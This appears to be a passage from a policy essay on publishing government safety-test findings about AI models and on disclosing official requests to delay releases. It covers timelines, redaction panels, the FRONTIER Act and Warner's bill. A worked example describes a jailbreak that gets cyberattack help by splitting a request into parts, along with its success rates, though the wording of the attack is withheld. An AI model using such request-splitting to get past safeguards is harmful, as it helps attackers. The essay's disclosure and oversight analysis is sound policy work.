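| 30 | 31 March | The developer installs a new classifier, and CAISI starts testing it with fresh attacks |
| 37 | 7 April | CAISI finishes the new tests and sends the developer a draft summary |
| 44 | 14 April | The developer replies, and the panel rules on disputed redactions |
| 45 | 15 April | CAISI publishes the summary with the developer's reply |

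The published summary might read:

> Users could get this model's help with a cyberattack by splitting a request into parts. We tried this 60 times with an ordinary customer's access, and it worked 18 times. The developer changed its safeguards on 31 March. We then tried 60 new attacks of the same type, and 2 worked. We have withheld the wording of the attacks and will review that decision in March 2028.

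This would tell a customer most of what they need to know. But with only 60 attempts, the true success rate after the repair could plausibly be from about 1% to 11%, so CAISI should add that range and avoid calling the problem solved. A water company that uses the model to write code might monitor its staff's use more closely, while someone who uses it to plan holidays could ignore the finding.

Attackers would learn little from the summary, because Anthropic already described this kind of attack in general terms in 2025 and the hard part is finding wording that works. The cleared reviewers would keep that wording. CAISI would send it to other leading developers immediately after confirming the attack, so that they could test their models before the summary appeared.

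If the developer hadn't fixed the flaw by 30 May (day 90), CAISI would publish a warning that left out the method. The panel could extend the deadline if a warning would do more harm than good, but it would have to set a new date. In 2025, Project Zero began a trial of publicly naming the affected product within about a week of reporting a flaw. Naming an AI model that early would be riskier, because anyone with an account could immediately start looking for a jailbreak.

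The FRONTIER Act's 30-day limit would have set publication for 31 March, before CAISI had checked the repair. The limit was meant for general assessments of how a company manages risk, and it suits them better than it suits a single flaw. For a flaw, it makes more sense to restart the count when the repair is ready, with 90 days as the outer limit.

### A request to delay a release

Requests to delay a release need a faster timetable, because the delay may end before the 45 days do. Suppose an ONCD official phones a developer on 3 May 2027 and asks it to delay a new model for two weeks while federal agencies fix their own systems. The official would have to put the request in writing by the next day, specifying the model, the reason, the end date and whether the developer was free to refuse. Congressional committees would get a copy by 6 May.

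By 10 May, ONCD would publish a short notice saying that it had asked the company to delay a model until 17 May for cybersecurity reasons and that the company had agreed. If the company hadn't announced the model, the notice could leave out its name until the release. ONCD would publish the letter itself within 30 days of the end of the delay, with any redactions the panel approved. If ONCD extended the delay, it would have to publish the new date and the reason.

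An official notice would protect the developer from rumours that officials had found something worse than they did. An official might object that a notice would cause alarm or move the developer's share price, but the press reported the request to OpenAI anyway.

The FRONTIER Act would help more with formal orders than with requests. It would let the Commerce Secretary restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". He could begin with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days and replace it with a renewable final order lasting up to 90. He would have to send every order to congressional committees within three days and publish the final ones, with redactions if necessary, but he wouldn't have to publish provisional orders.

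That gap matters because short orders may be the most common kind. The controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days. If Lutnick had used a provisional order under the bill, committees would have had a copy by 15 June, but he would have had to publish only his decision to lift it. *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that five Democratic senators complained in August that this order and other recent actions had "raised serious concerns about process, transparency, and strategic effect". Requiring provisional orders to be published within seven days would address much of that concern.

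The bill covers informal requests only in part. It makes the emergency procedure the only way for officials to take action with the "purpose or effect" of restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue if officials acted on that ground in any other way. The request to OpenAI might have been covered, since it had the effect of restricting GPT-5.6. But an official could avoid the rule by citing a lesser risk, and a developer that needs the government's goodwill is unlikely to sue. The bills on logging contacts with social media companies take a better approach because they require officials to report the contact itself, whether or not anyone complains.

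Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were also discussing a power to block unsafe models. If Congress grants that power, informal government requests will carry a stronger implied threat, which will strengthen the case for publishing those requests.

### Objections and replies

The industry has already complained about cost. *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, in the Washington Examiner, quotes a critic of the Great American AI Act who objected to its "aggressive auditing regime and data-sharing requirements". Staged disclosure would add much less work than an audit, because it uses findings that officials have already made and sent to the developer. The developer would have to read a draft, propose redactions and write a reply. That could still burden a small company with several findings in one month,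 so officials could combine minor ones in a quarterly summary.

Over-redaction is a more serious danger. Almost any detail about a model could help an attacker in some way, and officials get more blame for publishing too much than too little. The panel would face the same incentive. It would help if the panel had to publish each year how many redactions each developer and agency requested and how many the panel rejected. If it approved 98% of them, Congress would have reason to look at a sample of the redacted text. Expiry dates would help too, since officials would have to justify a redaction again to keep it.

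The hardest objection to answer is that developers may stop volunteering their models. A rule that binds only the companies that cooperate could leave the public knowing less than before, because officials would have fewer findings to publish. Officials could reduce this risk by publishing a list of major models that developers chose not to submit, which would give developers a reason to take part. Warner's bill would require companies to register advanced models with NIST, which would set up a way for them to attest that they had submitted a model for testing. If NIST published those attestations, a bank choosing between two models could see which developer had allowed the tests.

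Congress could also make submission compulsory. Warner's bill would require developers to give the NSA access to a frontier model, including its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), at least 21 calendar days before releasing it. A developer that failed to do so would have seven days to withdraw the model and give the NSA access, and would then be fined at least $100,000 a day. At the minimum rate, the fines would take 500 days to reach $50 million, so a large company in a hurry might decide to pay. The fine would need to grow with the company's revenue, as the European Union's does.

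Compulsory access would stop developers from withdrawing, but testers also rely on extra material that companies choose to give them, such as design documents. A developer that resented the rule could hand over the model and nothing else. The law could therefore require access to the model and publication of the findings, while promising to keep any extra material confidential. Developers would still have a reason to share that material, because a tester who understands a safeguard is less likely to publish a mistaken criticism of it.

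Mandatory testing doesn't guarantee publication either. Under Warner's bill, the NSA would share security guidance with developers after testing their models, but the testing provisions don't require the agency to publish the guidance or the results. The government could test every advanced model and tell only the companies what it found. To prevent this, Congress would have to require publication in the same law.

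Even with such a duty, the summaries might be too vague to use. A developer or a cautious agency could write that testers "identified areas for improvement, which the company is addressing", and readers would learn nothing useful. The FRONTIER Act doesn't define a "high-level summary", although the accompanying redacted report should make an empty one easier to spot. A better rule would list what every summary must include: the version tested, the type of fault, how often the attack succeeded, the test conditions and whether the repair worked.

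Officials could include every item on the list and still write a misleading summary. The accredited researchers could help, since they would have read more of the report than the public. They would be free to say whether they thought the summary was fair, without revealing anything the panel had withheld. If two or three of them said that a summary made a serious fault sound trivial, reporters and congressional committees would know which report to ask about.
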